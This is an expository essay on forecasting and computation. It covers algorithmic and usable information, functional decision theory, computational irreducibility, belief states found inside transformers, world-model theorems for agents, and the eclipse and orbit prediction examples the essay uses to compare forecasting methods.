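For example, if two people own copies of the same list of a million random decimal digits, each list takes about 3.32 million bits to describe. A program that prints both lists is hardly longer than a program that prints one, so the lists share about 3.32 million bits. Shannon's formula gives zero shared information for any two fixed strings, because neither is uncertain. When a random process generates the strings, the two measures tend to agree. After a thousand rounds of the three-bit model, the list of forecasts and the list of outcomes should share about 320 bits in the algorithmic sense, or 0.32 per round.

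Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use this measure to extend Reichenbach's principle to single objects. They argue that if the mutual information of two objects is well above zero, the objects have a common past, meaning that one influenced the other or something else influenced both. People usually reason about plagiarism this way. They infer a common past from a page of identical prose in two essays, without needing a thousand similar pairs for comparison. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (2015) makes the equivalent claim that causally disconnected objects should share no algorithmic information, apart from the constant.

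Janzing and Schölkopf describe two people who are each asked to write down 1,000 binary digits and who both write the same string, beginning 11001001000011111. The string is pi in binary, so it is easy to believe that each person thought of it alone. Someone who didn't recognize pi would think they must have agreed on the string beforehand.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. When two strings are identical, the information they share is K(x), which is small for pi because a short program can generate it. Suppose that program takes 1,000 bits, which is a generous estimate. To print exactly a million decimals, it also has to contain the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 more bits. Two copies of the first million decimals therefore share about 1,020 bits, or 0.03% of the 3.32 million bits shared by two copies of a random list of the same length. This percentage keeps falling as the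 lists get longer. The measure is useless for a single digit, because the unknown constant is larger than any amount of information two copies of a digit could share.

Algorithmic mutual information therefore fails as a definition of "correlated" for the argument about time travel. The forecaster's pi program matches the one next door perfectly, yet their mutual information is close to zero. The measure is still useful for assessing the claim that every match between forecast and outcome comes from a shared past. If two calculations agree on a long string that no short program can produce, somebody copied something, but they can agree on pi through arithmetic alone. That is why the match with the computer next door was hard to trace to any event that caused it.

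No program can compute K(x) for every string, so in practice people have to use substitutes. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that a message and its encrypted version clearly have a common past. Cryptographers believe that no efficient statistical test could reveal this connection for a well-encrypted message, although anyone who finds the key can see it at once.

### Supposing that the answer had been different

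The remaining approach comes from decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that a rational agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The proposal requires a relation between an agent's choice and an earlier prediction of it, as in Newcomb's problem, and the paper explains this relation with calculators.

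Suppose two calculators are computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, though not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function.

They compare this with two other relations. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it shows. If it had shown something else, she would have written something else, so what she writes causally depends on the calculator. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The Parisian calculator and another one in Tokyo are also both pink, but only by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

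Two calculators can agree without a common cause. All calculators on Earth go back to some of the same people, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. These would also agree, and no past event common to both would explain it.

In the pi case, the forecast and the printout both depend on the function that gives the millionth decimal of pi. The function's value varies only in supposition. If the digit had been 2, both machines would have printed a 2. Most people would explain the forecaster's success this way. The explanation also distinguishes her from someone whose favourite number is 1, who would have written a 1 whatever pi was. None of the other approaches distinguishes them so directly, but this one doesn't measure the correlation in bits.

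The weak point is the supposition, because the millionth decimal of pi could not have been 2, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true. If that decimal had been 2 and the rest had stayed the same, pi would have been a slightly larger number. The forecaster's arctangent formula gives a 1 for that decimal. If it had still been a formula for pi, she would have printed a 2, but if it had still given a 1, she would have printed a 1 and been wrong. Mathematics doesn't determine which of these two facts about the formula to hold fixed.

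Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the main drawback of their theory, compared with the better-established causal decision theory, is that it lacks a good account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. They considered avoiding such suppositions by having the agent imagine that it used a different function. But the agent must then also imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts as if that function behaved like the new one, which brings back the original problem. They regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though it may well be impossible for it to be false.

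The comparison is limited. A mathematician who supposes that the conjecture is false doesn't know that it is true, and she stops if she reaches a contradiction, so her case looks like logical uncertainty. Before the forecaster runs her program, "if the digit is a 2, both machines will print a 2" is clear, and the table of beliefs with 10% in each matching cell shows how to use it. But there is no generally accepted account of how to interpret "if it *had been* a 2" when the speaker knows that the digit is a 1.

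### Why doing the sum helps

Running her program helped the forecaster, even though it gave her no new information about the outcome by Shannon's measure. By the data-processing inequality, computing cannot add information about the outcome that was missing from the data. Shannon's measure assumes someone who can already use everything the data contain.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, remove that assumption. They start with a set V of the prediction rules that a particular person or machine is able to use. Each rule f looks at the data x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible outcome y. The usual penalty for a forecast is −log₂ f[x](y), which is small if the rule gave a high probability to what actually happened. Let H_V(Y | X) be the smallest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve with the data X, and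 let H_V(Y) be the smallest average penalty without them. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be lower, and computation can increase it.

We can check this with the random input N from 1 to 1,000,000, letting V be the rules that someone can follow in her head in a few seconds. Without any data, the best she can do is give each digit a probability of about 10%, for a penalty of 3.32 bits. Telling her N doesn't help her do better, so her usable information is practically 0, even though N determines the digit and holds 3.32 bits of Shannon information about it. If a computer instead calculates the digit from N and shows it to her, her penalty falls to 0 and she has 3.32 usable bits. The computer adds no Shannon information about the digit, but it puts the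 existing 3.32 bits in a form she can use.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, we could decrypt it and learn as much about an enemy's plans as we would from the plain text. In practice, we learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure that applies to single cases and can be negative. Suppose the forecaster gives 99% to the digit 1, divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine digits, and the printout is an 8. Her penalty is about 9.8 bits, which is 6.5 bits more than if she had ignored her calculation and called every digit equally likely.

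Unlike Shannon's mutual information, usable information has a direction. It can be easy to get from X to Y but hard to get back. For example, two large primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Mutual information can't show whether anything flowed from the future to the past, but someone might hope that usable information can. Xu and colleagues mention that if X causes Y, predicting Y from X is usually easier than predicting X from Y.

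However, this direction depends on which calculation is easier, and it need not follow the order of events in time. Suppose a government sends an order today, encrypted by a simple method with a public key, and publishes the plain text tomorrow. Anyone can use tomorrow's text to work out today's encrypted message, but working out the text from the message is practically impossible. Usable information runs from the later event to the earlier one, but tomorrow's publication did not cause today's message, so this kind of flow is no evidence that the future affects the present.

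### Randomness and structure for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask a related question about a single body of data: how much of it is structure that a limited observer can learn, and how much will look random to that observer? Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length is the epiplexity, or amount of structure, and the average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy, or amount of apparent randomness.

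The information in a million decimals of pi depends on how much time an observer has to compute them. An observer with enough time can generate every digit from a short program, so the information is small and nearly all structure. An observer without that time can do no better than treat the digits as random, at 3.32 bits each.

Finzi and colleagues prove something similar for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the output contains only k bits of Shannon entropy. For an observer limited to efficient methods, its entropy is nearly n bits, so a deterministic program has created almost n − k bits of apparent randomness. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

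Finzi and colleagues also tested how well language models (neural networks that predict sequences) could forecast deterministic processes called elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. For each of three rules, they started with random rows of 64 cells, applied the rule 48 times, and trained models to predict the final row from the first. The models soon learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern and left them little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they improved slowly but steadily with more computing power and learned a lot of structure.

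All three rules are deterministic, and each fits in eight bits. In Shannon's sense, the first row holds complete information about the last row under every rule. How well the models could forecast depended on whether there was a method they could learn and run.

A further experiment applied rule 30 only 8 times. A model learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as theoretically possible, but it did worse in the reverse direction, and the gap persisted.

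The measured amounts of structure are rough. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways, and one estimate is typically several times as large as the other, though the two usually rank datasets similarly. The difference between rule 15 and rule 30 doesn't depend on these details.

The data-processing inequality doesn't account for computation, which determines how much of the information in the data anyone can use before the outcome arrives. A forecaster who computes for longer may therefore predict further ahead from the same data, as the defenders of the time-travel phrase say, but she doesn't need any information from the future to do so.

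### Which calculation is a machine running?

Subjunctive dependence requires that two physical systems compute the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that no physical fact settles whether they do. He imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not, so that it displays −7336 for 6288 + 1048.

Perhaps the people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the foreign calculator does the same sum as ours and displays the answer differently. Or perhaps they use the sign as we do, and the machine computes a different function by adding the numbers and then reversing the sign of the result. We could take the machine apart and describe every component without finding out which is correct, because the difference lies in how people read the display.

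Hilary Putnam had taken a similar thought much further in 1988. He argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every simple automaton, because its successive states can stand for whatever states we like. By the same reasoning, a garden wall computes pi if we let its state in the first second stand for 3, its state in the next second for 1, and so on.

One reply is that a forecaster doesn't need to settle the matter. Anyone who knows about the minus signs can use the foreign calculator to predict ours perfectly, just as anyone who knows that a weather forecast is wrong every day can use it to predict rain. Relabeling the outputs this way doesn't change the mutual information. So the objection is a problem for subjunctive dependence, but not for correlation over inputs or in someone's beliefs.

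The wall is different because all the computing happens in the translation. Reversing a sign takes one short instruction, which we can write down before we see the display. But to write down which state of the wall stands for the millionth decimal, we first have to compute the millionth decimal, so nobody could use the wall to forecast a printout.

Another reply is to set a stricter standard for what counts as running an algorithm. David Chalmers answered Putnam in 1996 that a system must also be set up so that it would have passed through the right states if its input or earlier states had been different. The wall is not set up this way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea mathematically, describing both the machine and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable has a mechanism that sets its value from the values of others. The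 machine's model might include the voltage in every wire, and the algorithm's only a few quantities, such as the digits and what to carry. A translation connects the two models. The algorithm is a faithful account of the machine only if changing something in the machine has an effect that matches the effect of the corresponding change in the algorithm.

We can try this on a calculator that supposedly adds from right to left and carries, as children learn to do. For 6288 + 1048, it first adds 8 and 8, writes 6 and carries 1. Suppose an engineer thinks she has found the component that holds this carried 1. She runs a different sum, 6281 + 1041, which has no carry from the ones column, and notes the component's state. Then she runs 6288 + 1048, but forces the component into the state from the other sum. If the calculator works as she thinks, the tens column now gives 8 + 4 = 12 instead of 13,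 and the display shows 7326 instead of 7336. If it still shows 7336, she was wrong about the component, or the machine adds in some other way.

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. They measure how closely the algorithm describes the machine by the share of these tests in which the machine behaves as the algorithm predicts. They developed the theory for neural networks, whose inner workings researchers can measure and alter exactly. They point out that nobody can do the same with the weather, an economy or a brain.

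The test rules out the wall as a pi program, because painting the wall would change its state but wouldn't change any later "digits" in the way that such a program requires. The test can't decide between the two descriptions of the foreign machine in MacAskill's calculator example. Both pass every test, because relabelling the display turns one into the other. The formal accounts allow one machine to run several algorithms at once, without identifying one as what the machine is really doing.

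That does little to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in this example, because if the sum had come to 7337, our calculator would have shown 7337 and the foreign one −7337, whichever way we describe it. They also say they take no position on what sort of thing a computation is.

The program that divides 355 by 113 is a harder case. Asked for the fourth decimal, it gives 5, as does a program that computes pi. We could describe the division program as computing pi with an error that begins at the seventh decimal, or as computing a fraction without error. Suppose the fourth decimal of pi had been different. On the first description, the program's answer might have been different too, but on the second it would have stayed the same, because the result of dividing 355 by 113 does not depend on pi. Someone chose that fraction because it is close to pi, which supports the first description,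 but that is a fact about the program's history that testing its circuits will not reveal. Many real forecasts likewise come from a rule that agrees with the generating process over some range but works quite differently inside.

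## Whether a forecaster must copy the process it forecasts

NASA's *Saros Series Catalog of Solar Eclipses* puts the middle of the eclipse of 1 August 2008 at 10:22:12, on an astronomical time scale that runs about a minute ahead of ordinary clocks. Adding 6,585.32 days (6,585 days, 7 hours and 41 minutes) gives 18:03 on 12 August 2026. The catalogue lists an eclipse on that date at 17:47:06, so the calculated time is about 16 minutes late.

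This is the Saros cycle that ancient astronomers used. It works because three of the Moon's cycles come back almost to the same point together:

| Cycle | Length (days) | Number of cycles | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New moon to new moon | 29.53059 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Nearest the Earth to nearest again | 27.55455 | 239 | 6,585.54 |
| Through the plane of the Earth's orbit, in the same direction | 27.21222 | 242 | 6,585.36 |

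A solar eclipse requires a new moon close to the plane of Earth's orbit, and the Moon's distance from Earth affects whether it covers the whole Sun. A forecaster who predicts eclipses from the interval at which they repeat doesn't have to know any of this, and can find that interval by studying old eclipse records.

The rule is less accurate about location. The Earth turns almost a third of the way round in the extra third of a day, so the point of greatest eclipse moved from 72° east in 2008 to 25° west, near Iceland, in 2026. A traveller using only the Saros would have known the date of the 2026 eclipse but not which country to visit. The interval between eclipses also varies. Across the 72 eclipses in this family, which run from 1179 to 2459, it exceeds 6,585 days by between 6 hours 24 minutes and 8 hours 52 minutes, so the rule's timing is off by up to 77 minutes in a single step.

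Astronomers can do far better with the law of gravity. One way is to integrate the orbits numerically, in small steps. For each step of length Δt, they work out the acceleration due to gravity and then update the velocity and position:

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration · Δt

new position = old position + new velocity · Δt

With steps of one hour, getting from the 2008 eclipse to the 2026 one takes about 158,000 repetitions. (Real programs use more careful formulas, so that errors don't build up.)

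The positions in NASA's catalogue come from two theories, VSOP87 for the Sun and ELP-2000/82 for the Moon. Both are very long sums of sines and cosines. Astronomers derived them from the laws of gravity, but anyone can put in a date and get a position without calculating the positions for the days in between.

All three methods give forecasts that are correlated with the eclipse, but only numerical integration resembles what the Moon does, and even that treats the Moon as little more than a moving point. Describing prediction as running an algorithm correlated with the one that generates the outcome can therefore mean two things: that the outputs are correlated, or, more strongly, that the forecaster runs the same algorithm as the generating process or a similar one. The Saros satisfies the weaker claim but is a counterexample to the stronger one.

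The strong claim might still hold for forecasters that are good enough or can answer enough different questions. Several theorems and experiments are relevant to this question.

### Why an exact copy is too slow

The most faithful forecaster possible would be a full-size duplicate of the Sun, Earth and Moon, started on 1 August 2008 in exactly the state of the originals. But nobody could learn anything from it in advance, because the duplicate shadow would reach the duplicate Iceland at 17:47 on 12 August 2026, at the same moment as the real one.

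To be useful, a calculation has to get ahead. Suppose that it takes a time d to measure the starting state, and that each hour of the process takes s hours to calculate. The forecast for a time t after the start is ready at d + s·t, which is before the event only if

t > d / (1 − s).

If measuring takes 6 hours and the calculation runs at twice the speed of the process (s = ½), forecasts are useful only for events more than 12 hours away. At 144 times the speed, this minimum falls to just over 6 hours. As the calculation slows toward the speed of the process (s approaches 1), the minimum grows without limit.

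A forecaster can lower s by running the same steps on a faster machine or by finding a method with fewer steps. A computer can calculate 158,000 hourly steps for three bodies in a moment, while the Moon takes 18 years to go through them. The Saros needs only one step. The woman who forecast the millionth decimal of pi needed neither a faster machine nor a shorter method. The computer next door didn't start until noon, so she could have run the same program on an identical machine and still finished first, though few natural processes include such a delay.

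### Processes without a shortcut

We can find where the second hand of a clock will be after a million seconds with a single division. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to find their state after a million steps is to work through all million. He called this computational irreducibility. His main examples were cellular automata, including the elementary ones on which Finzi and colleagues tested language models, and he conjectured that most of the complicated-looking ones are irreducible. If the weather or an economy is like this, forecasting it would seem to require running a step-by-step copy on a faster machine.

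The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this conclusion assumes the forecaster wants every detail. Forecasters usually want only a summary, which may follow a simpler rule than the full process does.

They looked for such rules among the 256 elementary automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N and ran the original rule N steps at a time. Then they replaced each block by a single coarse cell, using a table that gives some different blocks the same value, so that information is lost. The attempt succeeds if it makes no difference whether one runs the automaton first and summarises afterwards, or summarises first and then runs a coarse rule. In symbols, for every starting row a,

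C(f^N(a)) = g(C(a)),

where f is the original rule, C is the summary and g is the coarse rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's example of rule 146 is easy to check by hand. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The pattern looks random. They grouped the cells in threes and counted a coarse cell as 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. Three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a coarse cell is 1 exactly when it and both its coarse neighbours were 1 three steps earlier. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules. Because a run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step, a forecaster can predict that a run of 100 will be 20 cells long after 40 steps without tracking the cells around it.

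Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under symmetry. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether they had failed on these for some deep reason or for lack of computing power. Rule 30 is also the rule the language models failed to learn over 48 steps.

The figure of 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is, because a coarse rule can be as complicated as the original. Rule 110 was the only elementary automaton known to be irreducible, and the simple coarse rule found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so a coarse cell that means "this block is 01010" is always 0 after the first step, and forecasting it perfectly gives us almost no information. More informative summaries of rule 110 kept most of the detail. With blocks of 11 cells, they could omit 463 of the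 2,048 possible blocks.

They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a less trivial summary by giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a predictable process. But the letters never affect the digits, so the example proves only that an irreducible automaton can have a predictable summary of this kind.

Even if a process is irreducible in detail, we may therefore still be able to forecast some of its broader features, though not necessarily the ones we want. The temperature of an office is a more encouraging case. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, each on a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. We can still forecast the temperature easily, without tracking the molecules.

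### What a perfect forecaster has to remember

We can approach the strong claim from the other end by asking what the best possible forecaster could not do without. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, answer this for a series of observations whose statistics don't change over time. They sort all possible pasts into groups, putting two pasts together if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

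Pr(future | past 1) = Pr(future | past 2).

These groups are called causal states. In the sea-temperature model, all pasts that end with the same temperature today belong to one causal state, because earlier readings don't improve the forecast.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique. Sufficient means that someone who knows only the current causal state can forecast as well as someone with the entire record. Minimal means that no other summary of the past that forecasts equally well takes less memory. Unique means that any other summary that forecasts as well and takes as little memory groups pasts in the same way. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that, as a result, any way of grouping pasts that keeps full predictive power either matches the causal states or splits them more finely, apart from cases with probability zero.

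Every perfect forecaster of a given series must remember enough to separate any two pasts that call for different forecasts. This is the best support that mathematics gives to the idea of a shared abstract pattern, but it doesn't show that a forecaster must copy the process. The theorems concern what a forecaster remembers and leave open how she calculates. They also apply only to perfect forecasts of the whole future, and a forecaster who accepts less accuracy or predicts only part of the future can remember less. Causal states, the groups of pasts that call for the same forecast, depend only on the statistics of the series, so two quite different mechanisms that produce the same series have the same causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they call an extremely weak sense, close to David Hume's idea that one kind of event regularly follows another.

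Even when a forecaster knows the true mechanism, forecasting its output is a different calculation from generating it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. Running the machine requires knowing its current position and tossing a coin for the random bit. A forecaster who starts watching partway through doesn't know the position, so she has to keep a probability for each one. Whenever a symbol appears, she multiplies the probability of each position by the chance that it would have produced that symbol, shifts each result to the next position, and rescales them to add up to 1.

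| Symbols seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row of probabilities is a belief state. Three of the four rows give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later symbols. In the last row, for instance, she knows that the symbol after next will be 0.

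The forecaster uses the machine's structure, since she needs its rules to update her probabilities. But instead of tossing coins as the machine does, she keeps track of probabilities, which the machine does not. She may also need many more states than it does. In another example from Shai and colleagues, the machine prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. This machine has 5 hidden states, and its forecaster has 36 belief states.

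### Belief states inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether networks that learn to predict such series form belief states. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. Then they used linear regression to look for the belief probabilities in the networks' internal activity.

One of the series came from a three-state machine whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The network's activity at each position consisted of 64 numbers, and a two-dimensional slice through them showed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression no longer recovered the fractal.

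The machine with 36 belief states gave a sharper test. Many of those states lead to the same forecast for the next symbol, and the training rewarded only that forecast, so the network could have merged them, but it kept them apart. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of states inside the network with the calculated distances between belief states and between next-symbol forecasts. R², the share of variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, was 0.95 for the belief states and 0.31 for the forecasts.

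These networks were small and had been trained only on the series in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, repeated the search in six openly available language models trained in the ordinary way on text. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden-state machines and had it predict each letter from the ones before. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, regression recovered the belief states from the models' activity with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the machine and the model.

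Good predictions alone would not have shown this. Balcells and colleagues calculated that, for most machines, a simple predictor would need only about the last three to five letters to match the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B. They acknowledge that a rule of thumb based on the last few letters could therefore predict as well without belief states. On half of the 20 machines in two of the four families, the smallest model was no better than a predictor that uses one letter.

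The stronger evidence comes from interventions. When the researchers overwrote the part of a model's activity that seemed to hold the belief state, its predictions stayed about as good as before if the new belief was the appropriate one, but became much worse if it was unrelated. So the models seem to use this information. It is uncertain how common this is, because the researchers chose machines that the models could already predict nearly as well as possible.

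This result comes closest to supporting the strong claim, because the networks kept track of hidden states without being told about them. But they track the forecaster's belief about the machine, which any perfect forecaster must have according to the theory of optimal prediction. They can do this without going through the machine's own steps.

### Does a successful agent need a model?

Several theorists have tried to prove that an agent, which must achieve goals and not just forecast correctly, needs an internal model of the world. The best known are the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who published the good regulator theorem in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

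Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that observes the state of a system and chooses a response. The state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to the same state. They interpret this fixed table of states and responses as a model of the system.

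A heater in a hut where the temperature would otherwise be 0 or 10 degrees, depending on the weather, can keep the hut at a steady 20 by adding 20 degrees in cold weather and 10 in mild weather. Its settings then correspond to the weather. Adding 45 and 35 degrees instead would keep the hut at a steady 45, which is just as good by the theorem's standard, because only steadiness matters. In a deep cellar that the weather doesn't reach, one of the best regulators is a heater left permanently on one setting. Because this heater also has a fixed response to each state of the weather, it would count as a model of the weather.

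Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this objection, citing a 2021 critique by John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations. They do not accept that responding to each state in a fixed way is enough for an agent to have a model of its environment. Conant and Ashby's regulator also observes the state before it responds, so it doesn't need to forecast anything, which is a further problem for the strong claim.

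Wentworth also proposed a fix, in which the regulator must store information from its observations before it receives one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, this information must include the probability of each possible state of the system given the observations. These probabilities are much like a belief state.

Richens and colleagues also rely on variety. They consider an environment with finitely many states, where an agent can get from any state to any other and the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities, which is a fairly modest standard. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes a world model as capturing selected properties that matter for its purpose, not every detail.

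The agent in the theorem sees the full state of the environment and accepts goals made up of up to n steps in sequence, including goals of the form "do this or that". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues show how to work out P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is like finding out what someone believes by offering them bets. The agent must try action a in state s ten times, and its first move commits it to aiming for either at most k arrivals in s′ or more than k. Suppose each try reaches s′ with probability P = 0.3. The chance of at most 2 arrivals is 38%, so for k = 2 a good agent aims for more than 2. The chance of at most 3 is 65%, so for k = 3 it aims for at most 3. Someone who sees only where the agent switches can infer that P is roughly 0.3.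 More attempts give a finer estimate. For P = 0.5 and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 with n = 51 attempts, and at most about 0.01 with n = 5,001.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that P cannot be determined from the choices of an agent with only one-step goals, even when the agent is optimal. In a state where every action leads to the same places with the same probabilities, any choice is optimal, whatever those probabilities are. No pattern of choices can rule out that the environment is like this, so P could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that seeks only the best immediate result can manage with a ranking of its options.

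An experiment tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents gained experience and could handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in line with the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked because the agents performed well on average.

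*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of those assumptions by extending the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. A random agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, though, and the estimate of the environment that one can extract from it is worse. The paper also shows that simpler goals, with at most two alternatives each, are enough.

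These theorems show that a sufficiently versatile agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. The extraction procedure does little of the computation itself, unlike the translation that would turn a garden wall into a program for computing pi. However, Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Since the proof depends only on behaviour, it would also apply to a gigantic table listing the right move for every goal and situation, even though such a table wouldn't be running anything like the algorithm of its environment.

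### Predicting orbits without Newton

The experiments on belief states used artificial series with a few hidden states. Planets are a harder test, and physicists know exactly which law a network should learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

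They then gave the network a small amount of further training on a related task, outputting the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had worked out its forecasts from forces should have learned this easily, but this network's answers were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity that best fit the answers for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. One of the five formulas was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a single mass, and did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

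Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right. When the networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves.

This result may be compatible with that of Shai and colleagues, whose network distinguished states even when they gave the same next-symbol forecast. Shai and colleagues looked for information in a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. A network may well hold information that it doesn't use for such learning. The series with 36 belief states is also far simpler than Othello.

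Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, thought that the failure with planets might have a more mundane cause in how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly, so it lacked reliable distances and could hardly discover a law that depends on them.

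The researchers trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using plain numbers for the coordinates and adding some noise to make the networks robust. They varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, the measurements that define an ellipse, such as its long and short axes, could be read from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. With only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity.

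So the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, arrived at either of two methods. One is Kepler's, which finds the ellipse that fits the past and continues along it. The other is Newton's, which works out the force and takes a step, as the simulated planets themselves did. Kepler's method gave the better long-range forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Here the network that resembled the generating process more closely was the worse forecaster. (These are readings by linear regression, which can find only what the researchers thought to look for.)

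Liu and colleagues nevertheless prefer Newton's method, and speculate that only a forecaster with the underlying law can handle situations very unlike those it has seen. The eclipse shows why this is plausible. If something had knocked the Moon off course on the night of 11 August 2026, the Saros would still have predicted the eclipse for 18:03 the next day. A network that fits ellipses to the last 100 positions would have kept mixing positions from before and after the change for some time. Someone integrating the orbits could have measured the Moon's new position and velocity, restarted the calculation from there, and known before morning that the shadow would miss Spain.

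## How a forecast turns into an action that depends on its consequences

A traveller in Madrid who has a room in Soria and hears at midnight that the Moon is off course still has to decide whether to go. She needs one forecast of what will happen if she goes and another of what will happen if she stays at home, and she has to know which result she would prefer.

Textbooks of decision theory describe such a choice in four steps:

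1. List the available actions.
2. Forecast the outcome of each one.
3. Rank the outcomes by how much one wants them.
4. Take the action whose forecast comes out best.

If the forecasts are probabilities, steps 2 and 3 combine into a score for each action a:

V(a) = Σ Pr(o | do(a), D) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, D is the data the agent has, and U(o) is how much she values outcome o. The term do(a) marks an intervention, which means she considers what would follow if she did a, regardless of what usually leads people to do it.

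Suppose the traveller values a total eclipse at 10, a partial one at 1, a cloudy sky at 0 and the trip itself at −3. Each place has a 70% chance of a clear sky. Going to Soria then scores 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 and staying at home scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she goes. If she learns that the shadow will miss Spain and leave only a partial eclipse there, going scores 0.7 × 1 − 3 = −2.3, so she stays at home.

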